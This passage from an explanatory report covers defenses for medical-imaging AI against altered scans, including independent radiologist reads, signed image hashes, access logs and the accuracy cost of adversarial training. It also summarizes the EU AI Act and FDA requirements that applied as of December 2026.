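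*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, however, found that the type of output shown had no significant effect on how radiologists assessed lung nodules. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat the output as either right or wrong. A short instruction, such as "Do not use this result; read the scan yourself", may therefore work better than a score. None of these studies tested a warning about a possible attack.

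### Reading the scan without the model's answer

A clinician who takes over a flagged case should not see the model's diagnosis before assessing the case. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which medical professionals followed incorrect suggestions from algorithms, especially when they had little information to check them against.

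Clinicians who form an opinion before seeing a model's output may have some protection against its errors. In the lung nodule study, radiologists made their own assessments first and revised them after seeing the model's output. They changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments. In 23 of the 27 cases where they changed the list of nodules, they added some. If this pattern is general, a model that falsely reports a nodule would mislead radiologists working this way more often than one that misses a nodule they have already found.

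A hospital could test its own staff with the method in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI results and three times with fake ones. The team had deliberately made 12 of the fake results wrong.

Having a radiologist read the flagged scan independently is a good safeguard against small pixel changes, but a poor one against attacks that add or remove tumors, such as CT-GAN, which also fooled radiologists.

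### Signatures, access and logs

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed, however normal it looks:

1. The scanner computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signature.
3. Just before the clinical model runs, software recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with the scanner's public key.
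4. If the check fails, the software withholds the prediction and retrieves the original.

Changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a different hash. Signatures can therefore catch the attacks that are hardest for OOD detectors to catch, including minimal changes, detector-aware attacks and edited tumors, as long as the attacker made the change after the image was signed. The signature should also cover the patient's identity and the date, because otherwise a genuine signed scan of another patient would pass.

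Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* that signatures and watermarks require control over how images are made and distributed, and can't verify images that already exist. A hospital will therefore receive unsigned scans from outside centers. Compression and other routine processing also break a signature, so the hospital must re-sign the file after each step, and every computer that can sign becomes a target. A signature also doesn't detect a patch on the camera lens, because the patch alters the image before it is signed.

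Access controls keep outsiders away from the files, but a fraudulent clinic may have a valid account. Upload limits can slow such a clinic down if it needs hundreds of attempts to find an alteration that works. Logs can help staff spot the search, because the attempts will often be nearly identical images. For each prediction, the hospital should record who sent the file, its hash, the detection score, the model's answer and the software versions, and store the log where people who can edit scans can't change it. If an attack is discovered later, staff can use the log to find the other patients it affected.

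### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the clinical model itself harder to fool, so it can help when the detector misses an attack. Neethunath and colleagues tested it on five networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They trained with changes of up to 2/255 and tested on 660 images with changes of up to 4/255, using two of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

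| Network | Unaltered images: standard, then adversarial training | Attacked images: standard, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7%, then 82.3% | 12.7%, then 73.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.5%, then 70.2% | 0.3%, then 47.0% |
| ResNet50 | 88.9%, then 60.2% | 0.0%, then 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0%, then 46.5% | 0.0%, then 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2%, then 70.2% | 0.0%, then 0.2% |

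ConvNeXt gained the most and lost the least. The results for some of the other networks look unreliable, because an attack should not make a model more accurate. After adversarial training, ResNet50 was right on 60.2% of unaltered images but 82.7% of images attacked with FGSM, and DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 show the same pattern. The team trained each network only once, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

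When attacks are rare, adversarial training would cause far more errors than it prevents, even with ConvNeXt's loss of 5.5 percentage points. In a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, 10 of them attacked, a loss of that size would mean about 5,500 more wrong answers on legitimate scans and about six fewer on attacked ones. Overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 8% of images were attacked. A hospital might still accept the loss if a successful attack did far more harm than an ordinary error, or if training against smaller changes reduced accuracy less. A detector, by contrast, doesn't change the model's answers on unflagged patients.

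### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't prescribe OOD detection or any other technique, so a manufacturer could try to comply with signatures, adversarial training or a combination of methods.

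These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it took effect on July 27, 2026 and set two dates:

- December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include risk assessment and pricing in health insurance
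- August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices

Both dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply either way. A hospital could therefore keep using an older device that has no defense against attack inputs.

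Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers rejected a proposal to take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime, so the Act will apply alongside the existing device regulations. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify where those regulations already give equal or better protection, so that the overlapping AI Act requirements can be dropped. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. An attack detector sold as an add-on for a medical device might fit that definition and become subject to the high-risk rules itself.

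### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no final guidance yet on AI-enabled devices as a whole, because its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is still a draft. The agency gave the final version second-tier priority in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

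In the draft, the FDA warns that devices can be sensitive to differences between development data and the data they receive in use, and that users may not notice such changes. It also recommends that manufacturers describe any alert thresholds that users can adjust. It asks who may change a setting, what training they need, whether the setting applies to one patient or a whole hospital network, and how users can tell which setting is active. Manufacturers would have to answer the same questions about a built-in OOD detector with an adjustable threshold.

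Refitting a detector after a hospital buys a new scanner could require another FDA review. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can avoid this by describing planned changes in advance. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of software-based devices that can connect to the internet to plan for new cybersecurity vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device secure, and list its software components. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, updated in 2025, recommends controls such as authentication, data integrity checks, and logging.

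| Document | Status in December 2026 | Requires OOD detection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not applicable to medical devices until August 2, 2028 | No; requires suitable measures against attack inputs |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, non-binding | No |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, non-binding | No |
| Section 524B | Law, in force | No; requires general device cybersecurity |
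| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Final, non-binding | No |
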